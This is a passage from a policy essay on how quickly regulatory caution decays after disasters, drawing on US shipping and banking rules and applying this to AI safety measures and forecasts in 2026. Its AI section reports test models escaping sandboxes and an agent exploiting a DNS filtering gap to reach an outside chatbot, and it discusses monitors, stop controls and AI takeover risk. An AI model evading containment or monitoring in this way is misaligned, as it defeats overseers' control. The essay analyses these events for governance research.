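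Early research on feedback mostly examined programs that had become popular, so it showed that feedback could happen but not how often it does. Later studies have tried to measure feedback with natural experiments. Several compared US states that expanded Medicaid, the health program for poorer people, with states that didn't, and found that expansion raised voter turnout among the groups it was meant to help. That is good evidence of an effect on individuals over a few years, but researchers know much less about whether such effects are strong enough to save a law 20 years later.

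### Breaking up the old subsystem

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened after Congress passed general-interest reforms, which usually take a privilege away from an organized group to benefit the public. Such reforms disturb a policy subsystem, the circle of officials, legislators and interest groups that normally settles policy on a subject. Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the old subsystem, often by setting off market changes that are hard to reverse. If the subsystem survives, its members can wait for attention to fade and then regain what they lost.

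Airline deregulation is one example of a reform that lasted. Until 1978, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board protected airlines from competition. Congress then deregulated the industry and set a date for the board to close, so airlines that wanted their old protection back soon had no agency to ask. The airlines reorganized to compete, and those that couldn't merged or went out of business, leaving airlines that had built their businesses around the new system.

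The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, but it unravelled. It had left in place the procedures Congress used to grant the breaks, and lobbyists went back to the same committees and asked for new ones. President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that anyone forecasting only from which party held power would have expected him to protect the reform.

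Neither example is a safety rule, and deregulation has an advantage over safety rules because it lets firms do profitable things they couldn't do before. The argument about investment still applies to safety rules, because it depends on what firms expect. Patashnik and Zelizer suggest that when a law passes by a narrow margin, firms may doubt that the government will stick with it and put off adapting. Repeal is then easier, because there is less investment to protect when opponents take power. This may be happening with the chemical accident rule. One administration delayed and then rescinded the safer-technology studies, and the next restored them with a distant deadline, so plant managers had good reason to wait again.

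In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik used feedback to explain why laws are most vulnerable in their first decade. He thinks a law needs about that long to build a constituency. He cited the finding by Berry, Burden and Howell that a federal program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being changed or ended in each of its first ten years, and about a 1 percent chance of being ended outright. His explanation is plausible, but the risk would also fall with age if weak programs ended early, leaving the stronger ones.

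Patashnik and Zelizer applied the theory to Dodd-Frank three years after it passed. They expected voters to do little to defend the law, because its benefits were too spread out and distant, and they noted that opponents could later describe it as a response to a crisis long past. Congress had also left the banks' political power intact by giving regulators so much to decide. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the industry wanted to dilute the law more than repeal it, since repeal would create uncertainty and some oversight would give banks political cover. That is close to what has happened since, including the 2018 law and the tailoring rules.

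### Rules whose beneficiaries don't know who they are

Safety rules probably produce unusually weak feedback from the public. Suppose yearly hull inspections prevent one ferry sinking every 20 years. Hundreds of people are alive because of the rule, but none of them knows it, so none joins a group to defend it. Families of those who died in the original accident often do campaign, but they are few, and the rule came too late to help them. The ferry operators, however, know exactly what the inspections cost them. If the rule works, nobody sees a ferry sink for years, which removes the best argument for keeping it. Patashnik made a similar point to the Niskanen Center about public health regulations that slightly reduce the spread of disease. They may do a great deal of good, but it is hard to build a coalition around them.

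Any defenders a safety rule creates are therefore more likely to be firms. Some firms sell what the rule requires, such as audits, inspections or equipment. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that when a reform with widely spread benefits becomes self-reinforcing, it is often because the reform pays service providers who want to keep the income. Other defenders are regulated firms that have already complied.

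Repeal saves a regulated firm only the money it has not yet spent on complying. Suppose a rule makes each ferry operator spend $10 million on watertight doors and $1 million a year on drills. Before the doors are installed, repeal would save the operator both costs. Afterwards, it would save only the $1 million a year, and new competitors could start without spending the $10 million. The operator might then prefer to keep the door requirement and lobby against the drills. Feedback theory therefore implies that requirements for equipment should last longer than requirements for repeated work, provided that firms buy the equipment before opponents have a chance to repeal the rule.

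Past investment may partly explain the American cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the duty to maintain emergency pumps that plants had already bought, but dropped mandatory drills. The offshore regulator kept the requirement for a second shear ram and allowed less frequent tests. But the deadline for installing the second ram was still two years away then, so past investment can't be the whole explanation. Regulators may also keep equipment rules because they think equipment matters more than drills and tests.

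### The double-hull tanker

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is a better test because its main equipment rule, the double-hull requirement, has lasted 36 years. Congress passed the act after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil. The act required new tankers and oil barges to have two layers of steel with a space between them, so a collision or grounding is less likely to open a cargo tank. It also made shipowners liable for much more of the damage from a spill.

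The industry had reasons to resist the act. Knott (1993) wrote in *TANKER INDUSTRY PROGRESSING IN CLEARING UP OPERATIONS* that it "defied worldwide thinking on tanker safety". Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM* reported a tanker association's complaint that only six of 24 coastal states capped liability for damage, and a fear that responsible companies would leave the business to less careful ones. Some barge operators, especially family firms, thought the cost of double hulls would ruin them. WorkBoat's *Shipper support was key to OPA 90's success* reported that shippers and barge operators had embraced the act by its 25th anniversary. Firms that the rule had driven out were not among them, but this is also how Patashnik expects lasting reforms to work.

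Phasing in the requirement probably helped. New ships needed double hulls almost at once, while existing single-hull ships could sail until they reached a certain age. Double-hull ships made up 4 percent of the world's tankers in 1990 and 10 percent in 1994, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998). Each year more owners had already paid for double hulls, and fewer still had single-hull ships to protect. By contrast, railroads and chemical plants had years before their first deadlines for electronic brakes and safer-technology studies, so they could avoid the whole cost if one election went their way.

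Owners of double-hull tankers had a lot to lose from repeal. The National Research Council estimated that these tankers cost 9 to 17 percent more to build than single-hull ones and 5 to 13 percent more to run, so a competitor free to use single hulls could have undercut them. The cost to customers was small, since replacing the world's single-hull fleet would add about 10 cents to the cost of a barrel, or 0.5 to 1 percent of the delivered price of oil.

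International standards gave tanker owners another reason not to seek repeal. The United States acted alone when it required double hulls in 1990, but the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, soon added its own double-hull rules to the main treaty on pollution from ships. After that, repealing the US law would have done little for owners whose tankers traded around the world, because other countries would still have required double hulls.

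American ships that carry oil only between American ports help distinguish between these two explanations. International rules matter much less to them, and the law requires them to be built in the United States, where construction costs are far higher. The National Research Council expected the double-hull rule to hit this fleet much harder than the international fleet. GAO's *Maritime Industry* (2000) warned that few new double-hull vessels might replace the ships that had to retire. If international standards were all that kept the rule in place, we would expect Congress to have relaxed it for this fleet. Yet the phase-out ended on schedule, on January 1, 2015 (Helton 2014, *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers*).

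Liability seems to have done more to prevent spills than to preserve the double-hull rule. Between 1991 and 1995, no tanker or barge spilled more than a million gallons in US waters. The National Research Council found that double hulls couldn't have caused the improvement, since the first compulsory retirements of single-hull vessels didn't begin until 1995. It attributed part of the improvement to owners' fear of the cost of a spill and to better inspections. Liability gives owners some reason to want stronger hulls, but some large oil companies responded to the risk by leaving the tanker business, so liability alone might not have produced a double-hull fleet.

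Until 2015, the rule also exempted single-hull ships that unloaded at an offshore port or transferred their oil to smaller vessels at sea. International rules let old tankers sail for five more years if they carried less oil in some tanks, so that water would flow in through a hole before oil flowed out. The National Research Council said that this extension and the offshore exemption together "virtually nullified" the age limit for the largest tankers. The exemption may have helped the rule last by giving the owners of those ships less reason to fight it. Unlike most exemptions in this history, it had an end date and expired.

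### Why Glass-Steagall fell

At first, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 also gave an industry a strong reason to defend it. It made banks choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities, and the firms that chose securities gained a market without competition from banks. When the Federal Reserve let banks back into that market in the 1980s, the securities industry's trade association sued to stop it. The association was protecting the industry's profits, but this gave investors and depositors an organized defender.

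That defender later changed sides, because feedback that depends on firms' interests lasts only while those interests stay the same. By the late 1990s large securities firms wanted to merge with banks or buy them. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned a large securities firm. Existing law gave the new company only a few years to sell the businesses it could not keep, so it had an urgent interest in the repeal that Congress passed in 1999.

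Sunk capital did much less to protect the act than it did to protect the shipping rules. A shipowner can't recover the money spent on a second hull, but two financial firms can merge within months. International practice also worked against the act, because Germany and several other countries let one bank do both kinds of business, and American banks complained that this gave foreign rivals an advantage. The act also had nothing comparable to the tanker owners' new liability. Since all three supports were weak or missing, the comparison can't show which matters most. The domestic tankers suggest that sunk capital does, because their owners had the least help from international standards.

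Federal deposit insurance, created by the same 1933 law, supports the theory more clearly. Depositors can see the benefit, banks use it to attract customers, and an agency runs it. Congress has since repealed the law's main barriers between banks and securities firms but kept the insurance. Both provisions came from the same crisis and the same vote, so neither the size of the disaster nor the margin of passage can explain why they fared differently.

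Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that Glass-Steagall was an exception, since old laws are rarely repealed so late. Its repeal is still a reason for caution about the double-hull rule, because Glass-Steagall also looked permanent in 1969, when it was 36 years old, the age of the double-hull rule now.

### The case that attention simply moves on

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. He thinks the results tend to last because interest in the issue fades. A proposal reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back toward its normal level, and few people keep trying to change the outcome. He found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built up their own support.

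One advantage of the declining-attention account is that it explains both why enacted policies last and why rejected ones stay rejected. Many of the proposals that voters narrowly rejected were still not law decades later. A program that never existed can't have created beneficiaries or prompted investment, though firms may have invested in the arrangements it would have replaced. Freitas-Groff also used a broad set of policies, while feedback research began with famous successes such as Social Security.

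But firms could come to support a reform even if public support doesn't grow. Tanker owners, for example, could start to prefer double hulls without voters changing their views. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that organized interests matter more for durability than opinion polls taken when a law passes. An average across hundreds of policies could also hide a strong effect in a few industries.

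The theories differ most clearly about a rule whose subject stays in the news.

| Explanation | If the subject stays in the news | If people forget about it |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee's regulatory cycle | The rule holds, because politicians fear voters | Industry gets it weakened |
| Freitas-Groff's declining attention | More attempts to change the rule, in either direction | The rule mostly stays as it is |
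| Policy feedback | The rule holds if organized groups or firms depend on it | The same |

The Affordable Care Act stayed in the news for a decade. Opponents attacked it in Congress, the courts and the states, as Freitas-Groff's account would predict. Feedback better explains which parts survived. The Medicaid expansion, which covered millions of people and earned money for hospitals and insurers, lasted in most states. Congress removed the penalty for being uninsured, a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs. Economists valued the last two, but they had few organized supporters. Attention didn't protect the law as Coffee might expect, because much of that attention was hostile.

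The oil-train brake requirement is the opposite case. Few people were following the subject by 2018, so if declining attention were the only factor, the requirement should have survived. Feedback theory predicts that it would be vulnerable, because railroads hadn't yet had to buy the brakes, and it was repealed. Freitas-Groff's explanation probably works better for laws that only a new public campaign can change than for agency rules, because a company that pays to comply with a rule every year remains aware of it.

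### Europe's bank rules

By 2018 Europe had undone far less of its post-crisis regulation than the United States, although Coffee thought it had arguably done less to begin with. Europe was also planning to strengthen enforcement, after criminals had used its banks to launder money. Coffee's main explanation was that no single party controls the EU, but he worried that Europe was only at an earlier point in the cycle. He also suggested that Britain's departure might be distracting everyone.

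The history of limits on bankers' bonuses supports his main argument. US regulators never finished the incentive-pay rule that Dodd-Frank required, while the EU adopted a cap in 2013 that generally limits a banker's bonus to one year's fixed pay, or two years' if shareholders agree. The EU has kept the cap, but Britain, where one party usually controls the government, scrapped it in 2023 after leaving the EU. Britain had opposed the cap from the start, so the comparison is an imperfect test of the argument.

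Events in 2025 give more support to the idea that Europe is only slower to loosen its bank rules. In June the European Commission postponed new capital rules for banks' trading businesses for a second time, until January 2027. It also proposed that month to lower capital requirements for some securitizations, bundles of loans sold to investors, which were the kind of product at the center of the 2008 crisis. In December the European Central Bank recommended simplifying the capital rules, though it said banks should stay as resilient as before. These steps are modest compared with the American changes, and most of Europe's post-crisis rules remained in force. But they show that the EU can loosen bank rules without one party taking control.

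International standards helped preserve the double-hull requirement, but the Commission justified the delay partly by pointing out that other countries, including the United States, had not yet adopted the same rules. An American port can turn away a single-hull tanker whatever flag it flies, so strict American rules put pressure on foreign shipowners. But the EU can't make American banks hold more capital at home, and its own banks can argue that strict rules put them at a disadvantage.

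## How durable caution about AI has been so far

Like Europe's banks, technology companies have argued that strict rules put them at a disadvantage, and some governments have already weakened their first rules on artificial intelligence. No disaster had prompted those rules, so these cases show how fast a government can reverse an AI rule, but not how long a post-disaster rule would last. The incidents that might lead to such rules began only in the summer of 2026, and most of the evidence since then comes from measures that companies imposed on themselves.

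### Rules reversed without a disaster

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on October 30, 2023. One provision required developers to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and to share their safety-test results. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but never finished it. The department kept the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up to test models, after the order was revoked, but removed the word "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025.

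The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties phase in over several years. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly a correction to the schedule, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

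Colorado's governor signed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026, and in May 2026, before anyone had to comply with it, they replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027. As with the brakes for oil trains, a distant deadline gave opponents time to act before companies had spent much on complying.

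Other AI rules have held. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, has applied since January 2026. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected that the ban would have blocked state rules without creating any federal ones (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Congress could try again, and a single federal law could override many state rules.

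None of these rules was based on an accident investigation. A government that wants to weaken a post-disaster rule may have to explain why it now rejects the investigators' findings, as US agencies do in court. An AI rule passed after an accident might therefore be harder to reverse, but legislators would probably also write it more hastily.

### What companies kept after their pauses

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real outside systems in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test environment, and Anthropic had mistakenly given its models internet access.

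OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once that work met stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold.

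The incident was only one reason for the August pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The pause therefore can't show how much caution the incident alone produced.

Some of the controls outlasted the pause. OpenAI had previously monitored only some of the training in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all such reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as one called Sol. It also separated risky work from the internet more thoroughly. The research on policy feedback suggests that the separation will last longer than the monitoring, because OpenAI has already paid to rebuild its systems, while monitoring continually uses extra computing power. OpenAI estimates this extra computing power at about 20 percent of that used by the work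 it monitors.

The new controls fell short within five weeks. On September 20 an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which turns website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account from 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's August policy required staff to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top priority, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours.

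OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the pause would last until the company had confirmed the gap was closed and had run more simulated attacks on the system. Work resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI had set conditions for ending the pause, so its short length does not by itself show that caution faded, and how long the new controls last is a better measure.

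OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes those controls. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through the barriers. A central "Control Room" can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if researchers didn't build a stop function into their own programs. Output also stops if the Control Room fails. The system doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the order.

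OpenAI also requires a safety review before employees can use a model in their normal work, and another before public release. The offline rule covers only the research stage. Once a model passes the first review, it can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behavior and on monitoring.

All these controls are company policy, so OpenAI can change them without publishing a proposal or answering comments. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions, and any employee can nominate an incident for disclosure, 日本時事新聞 reports. These arrangements make it harder to weaken a control unnoticed, but they don't give anyone outside the company a right to block the change. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety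 arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though it called the most rigorous version an aspiration.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced an end to the suspension. It may have a reason to restore access eventually, because a stored copy of the web can't fully show how a model would behave on live sites.

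Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. It does not count as a response to the earlier incidents, because Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it.

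If that is right, the delay is evidence that a company can become more cautious as its models grow more powerful, without an incident prompting it. A forecaster who counted the delay as the result of an incident would overstate how much caution incidents produce. How much Anthropic gave up by delaying is also unclear. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computers for later stages of training instead. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by only days.

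Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei hopes to formalize such steps over time, but until then competition will make them hard to keep. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, a company that repeats such delays many times will lose its place unless its rivals slow down too.

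The oldest of these measures is about five months old, so it is too early to estimate a half-life. OpenAI responded to its second incident by adding controls, and there is no sign yet that the measures are being weakened the way waivers weakened the offshore drilling rule in its first two years.

### What governments have done

The European Commission could respond to the incidents under existing law, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2, 2025. The maximum fine is 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported on October 17 that the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month, though Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI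 and Anthropic*, notes that the decision might slip into January. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

These would be the first formal cases under the act's rules for general-purpose models, so they could set a precedent for how strictly the Commission interprets those rules. But a later Commission could open fewer cases without changing the law.

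The United States has relied on voluntary agreements. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Companies also go through a voluntary federal review, but as of August the government had not published its details. A future president would not need to repeal any of this, since a company could stop taking part.

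Congress does not appear to have passed a safety law for frontier AI by early December. The most far-reaching bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw AI systems that far exceed human abilities and pause advanced AI development, according to an article critical of the bill, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026).

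The companies have asked for milder laws. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) states OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and gives evaluators the same access as employees. It would also limit how fast companies let AI improve itself and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

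Coffee's theory gives no reason to expect an industry to request regulation soon after an incident. The companies may want protection from less careful rivals, or they may prefer rules they already follow to stricter ones that Congress might write later. Whatever their motive, a company would have reason to defend a law that makes competitors match its existing safeguards, much as owners of double-hull tankers had little to gain from letting single-hull ships back in.

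Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation had become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature. Most bills will also need 60 votes in the Senate. These requirements make a law less likely to pass, but one that did pass would have support from both parties. Ragusa's research suggests that laws passed under divided government are more durable in the long run.

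By January, six months will have passed since the first incident. That is a short time to write a law, but public attention can fade in that time unless further incidents renew it.

### How an AI rule can drift

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer has extra duties, such as testing it for dangers and reporting serious incidents. Because the threshold is a fixed number, the rule's effect is likely to change as AI technology changes.

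Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. In 2026 a company uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model capable of serious cyberattacks, so the extra duties apply. By 2028 a rival could train an equally capable model with about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold, so the presumption would not apply.

As chips get cheaper, however, more companies can afford to train a model above 10^25 operations, just as inflation pushed more banks over Dodd-Frank's fixed-dollar thresholds. The rule could therefore cover more models every year, and look stronger by a count of regulated companies, while missing a growing number of dangerous models.

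Companies also use computing power to run models after training them. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. A threshold based on training applies in the same way whether a company runs one copy of a model or 10,000, even if 10,000 copies can do things that one can't.

The summer's incidents exposed a similar gap, because they happened during testing, before the public could use the models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission may have to overcome that objection in its first cases. If the lawyers are right, the law covers less of the danger as companies build more powerful models and keep them in-house for longer.

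The act lets the Commission prevent some of this drift by changing the threshold, or by designating a model below it as a systemic risk if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but the legislature has to adopt them. Galvin and Hacker's work on drift would suggest that the effect of these powers depends on whether officials use them, and developers near the threshold will have reason to lobby them not to.

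A rule can instead depend on what a model is able to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the AI Act, uses legal computing thresholds, but the company's separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. When OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools, regardless of how much computing its training had required. Testing for abilities can catch a small but dangerous model, but it depends heavily on who does the testing, because a lenient tester could exempt a model even if the rule's text stayed the same.

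## Putting decay into forecasts of AI caution

The safeguards that AI companies adopted in 2026 are too new to show how quickly caution fades, but anyone who forecasts AI risk has to assume a rate. A forecast that raises caution after an incident and never lowers it assumes that governments and companies will stay as cautious for years as they were in the first few months.

### What published models assume

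Some forecasters deliberately leave the response out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it describes how fast AI could advance if nobody held it back. Anyone who wants to predict what will actually happen has to add the response.

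The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the risk into a chain of premises and considers whether people would notice AI systems seizing power and stop them in time. He thinks serious incidents would probably lead to wider changes, such as product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even bans on some automated systems. He also gives reasons why these might not be enough, including competition between developers. When discussing these responses, he doesn't estimate how long they would last.

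Economists often assume a planner who weighs costs against benefits and never forgets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that a richer society is willing to give up more for safety, so risk can rise at first and then fall as the economy grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), society learns about a technology's dangers over time, and the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. These models mainly describe what a good policy would be, and they weren't built to predict whether voters would still support it after five years without a disaster.

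*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) studies a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and assumes the regulator will keep it in place until AI surpasses top human experts. In the main scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk falls to 8 percent if the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule and keeps using spare computing power for safety. The regulator would have to keep the cap in place for up to 30 months. US agencies delayed or waived both the offshore well control rule and the chemical accident rule sooner than that.

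In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a disaster lowers risk only temporarily. AI systems in the model divert some of their capacity from useful work to tasks that only earn them reward. As the total diverted grows, so does the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. After such a loss, the risk drops from 4.88 percent to 2.97 percent, then rises again as firms rebuild their AI capacity. Firms rebuild because each one ignores the small amount it adds to everyone's risk, not because they became careful and then forgot. A forecaster could therefore predict a temporary fall in risk without assuming anything about memory.

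The AI Futures Project has also modelled Anthropic's recent measures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the one-off six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait before using a new model for research would have several times the effect if it applied throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development. It would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

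### A simple model of decay

A forecaster can use three numbers to add decay to a model. Each incident raises caution by an amount *J*, incidents happen *r* times a year on average, and the added caution fades exponentially at a rate *d* per year. The added caution then has a half-life of (ln 2)/*d* years and averages *rJ*/*d* in the long run.

If a serious incident happens every two years on average, and half of the added caution is gone after three years, then *d* is 0.23 and added caution averages about 2.2 times the jump from a single incident. Halving either the half-life or the number of incidents would halve that average.

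The long-run average can mislead someone whose forecast covers only a few years, because caution takes several half-lives to build up. With an eight-year half-life, caution would on average reach only 35 percent of its long-run level after five years. For short periods, a more useful figure is the average share of one incident's effect that remains over the next *T* years, which is (1 − e^(−*dT*))/(*dT*).

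The half-lives in the table are illustrations, since nobody has measured one for AI caution. In the American cases, agencies first weakened several of the rules within one to three years. Eight years is about as long as one party usually holds the White House, and 50 years is Freitas-Groff's estimate for the effect of a close referendum.

| Half-life of caution | Average share left over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 15 years |
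|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 years | 89% | 59% | 28% |
| 8 years | 96% | 81% | 56% |
| 50 years | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A forecaster could use these shares in an argument like Carlsmith's. Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of stopping a dangerous AI system when they are as cautious as just after an incident, and a 40 percent chance once the added caution is gone. If that added caution has a three-year half-life, the chance of stopping the system averages about 64 percent over five years. With a one-year half-life, it averages about 51 percent. A forecaster who ignored decay would use 80 percent throughout.

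Even these averages are too optimistic if most of the danger comes late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, with three quarters of the danger in the last three months. If an incident happens at the start and caution has a one-year half-life, caution averages 62 percent of its initial level over the 18 months, but only 39 percent over the last three. Weighting each period by its share of the danger gives an average of 46 percent.

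### Where the simple model goes wrong

A constant rate of decay removes the most caution in the first year, but Congress is most likely to repeal part of a landmark law about ten years after passing it. Suppose the yearly chance of repeal is 5 percent for the first four years, 15 percent for the next six and 3 percent after that. Then 81 percent of laws survive four years, 31 percent survive ten and 23 percent survive twenty. A constant rate that matches the ten-year figure would put survival at 62 percent after four years and 9 percent after twenty, both too low.

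The rate should also depend on who holds power. In research Ragusa described for LegBranch, divided government reduced the hazard of repeal by 25 percent. The hazard was 20 percent lower when the party that passed the law still controlled at least one chamber. If both conditions hold and the effects multiply, a 10 percent hazard becomes 6 percent.

When the parties alternate in power, caution can rise as well as fall, as it did with the offshore well control rule. If a forecaster sets caution at 80 under one party and 30 under the other, and each governs half the time, the average is 55, but caution at any given time is either 80 or 30. For forecasts that end before President Trump's term does in January 2029, the forecaster can leave out a change of party in the White House.

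#### Statutes, regulations and enforcement

Statutes, regulations and enforcement fade at different speeds, so each needs its own decay rate. If their half-lives were 50, 8 and 3 years, for example, then after five years the statute would keep 93 percent of its original strength, the regulation 65 percent and enforcement 31 percent. If each protects people separately, the average is 63 percent.

But an unenforced regulation may protect nobody, and inspectors can't enforce a repealed one. If protection requires all three, the shares should be multiplied, which leaves 19 percent. The combined half-life is then 2.1 years, shorter than that of enforcement alone. Multiplying overstates the decay if the estimate for enforcement already includes losses caused by repeal, or if companies obey the rule without being inspected. Still, most disagreements about half-lives would change the result by less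 than the gap between 63 and 19 percent.

#### Drift and lasting knowledge

An agreement can also weaken while everyone complies with it. Gan models a pause between two countries in which the leader starts six months ahead. Both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A country that secretly resumed development at the start would therefore need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier, but one that resumed after two years would need only 5.7 months. The other country would have less time to respond, so it would have to pay for closer monitoring.

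In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. The agreement can last 25.5 months if both countries also commit to verified safety research, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved instead. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Gan assumed the payoffs behind these figures, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than the exact number of months.

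The time needed to catch up halves about every 1.9 years. If an agreement's protection shrank at that rate, and political support for the agreement had a half-life of eight years, the two effects together would halve the protection about every year and a half.

However, knowledge from safety research can remain after governments lose interest in caution. In both of Gan's papers, this knowledge also protects later models. On the figures in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of research at the normal level reduces the danger at every later level of ability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Methods developed for today's models might not work on much stronger ones, though. Forecasters should track safety knowledge separately from willingness to slow down, because the knowledge can last longer. Decay also gives governments and labs a reason to do safety research early, while caution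 is high.

#### Feedback and the caution that would have come anyway

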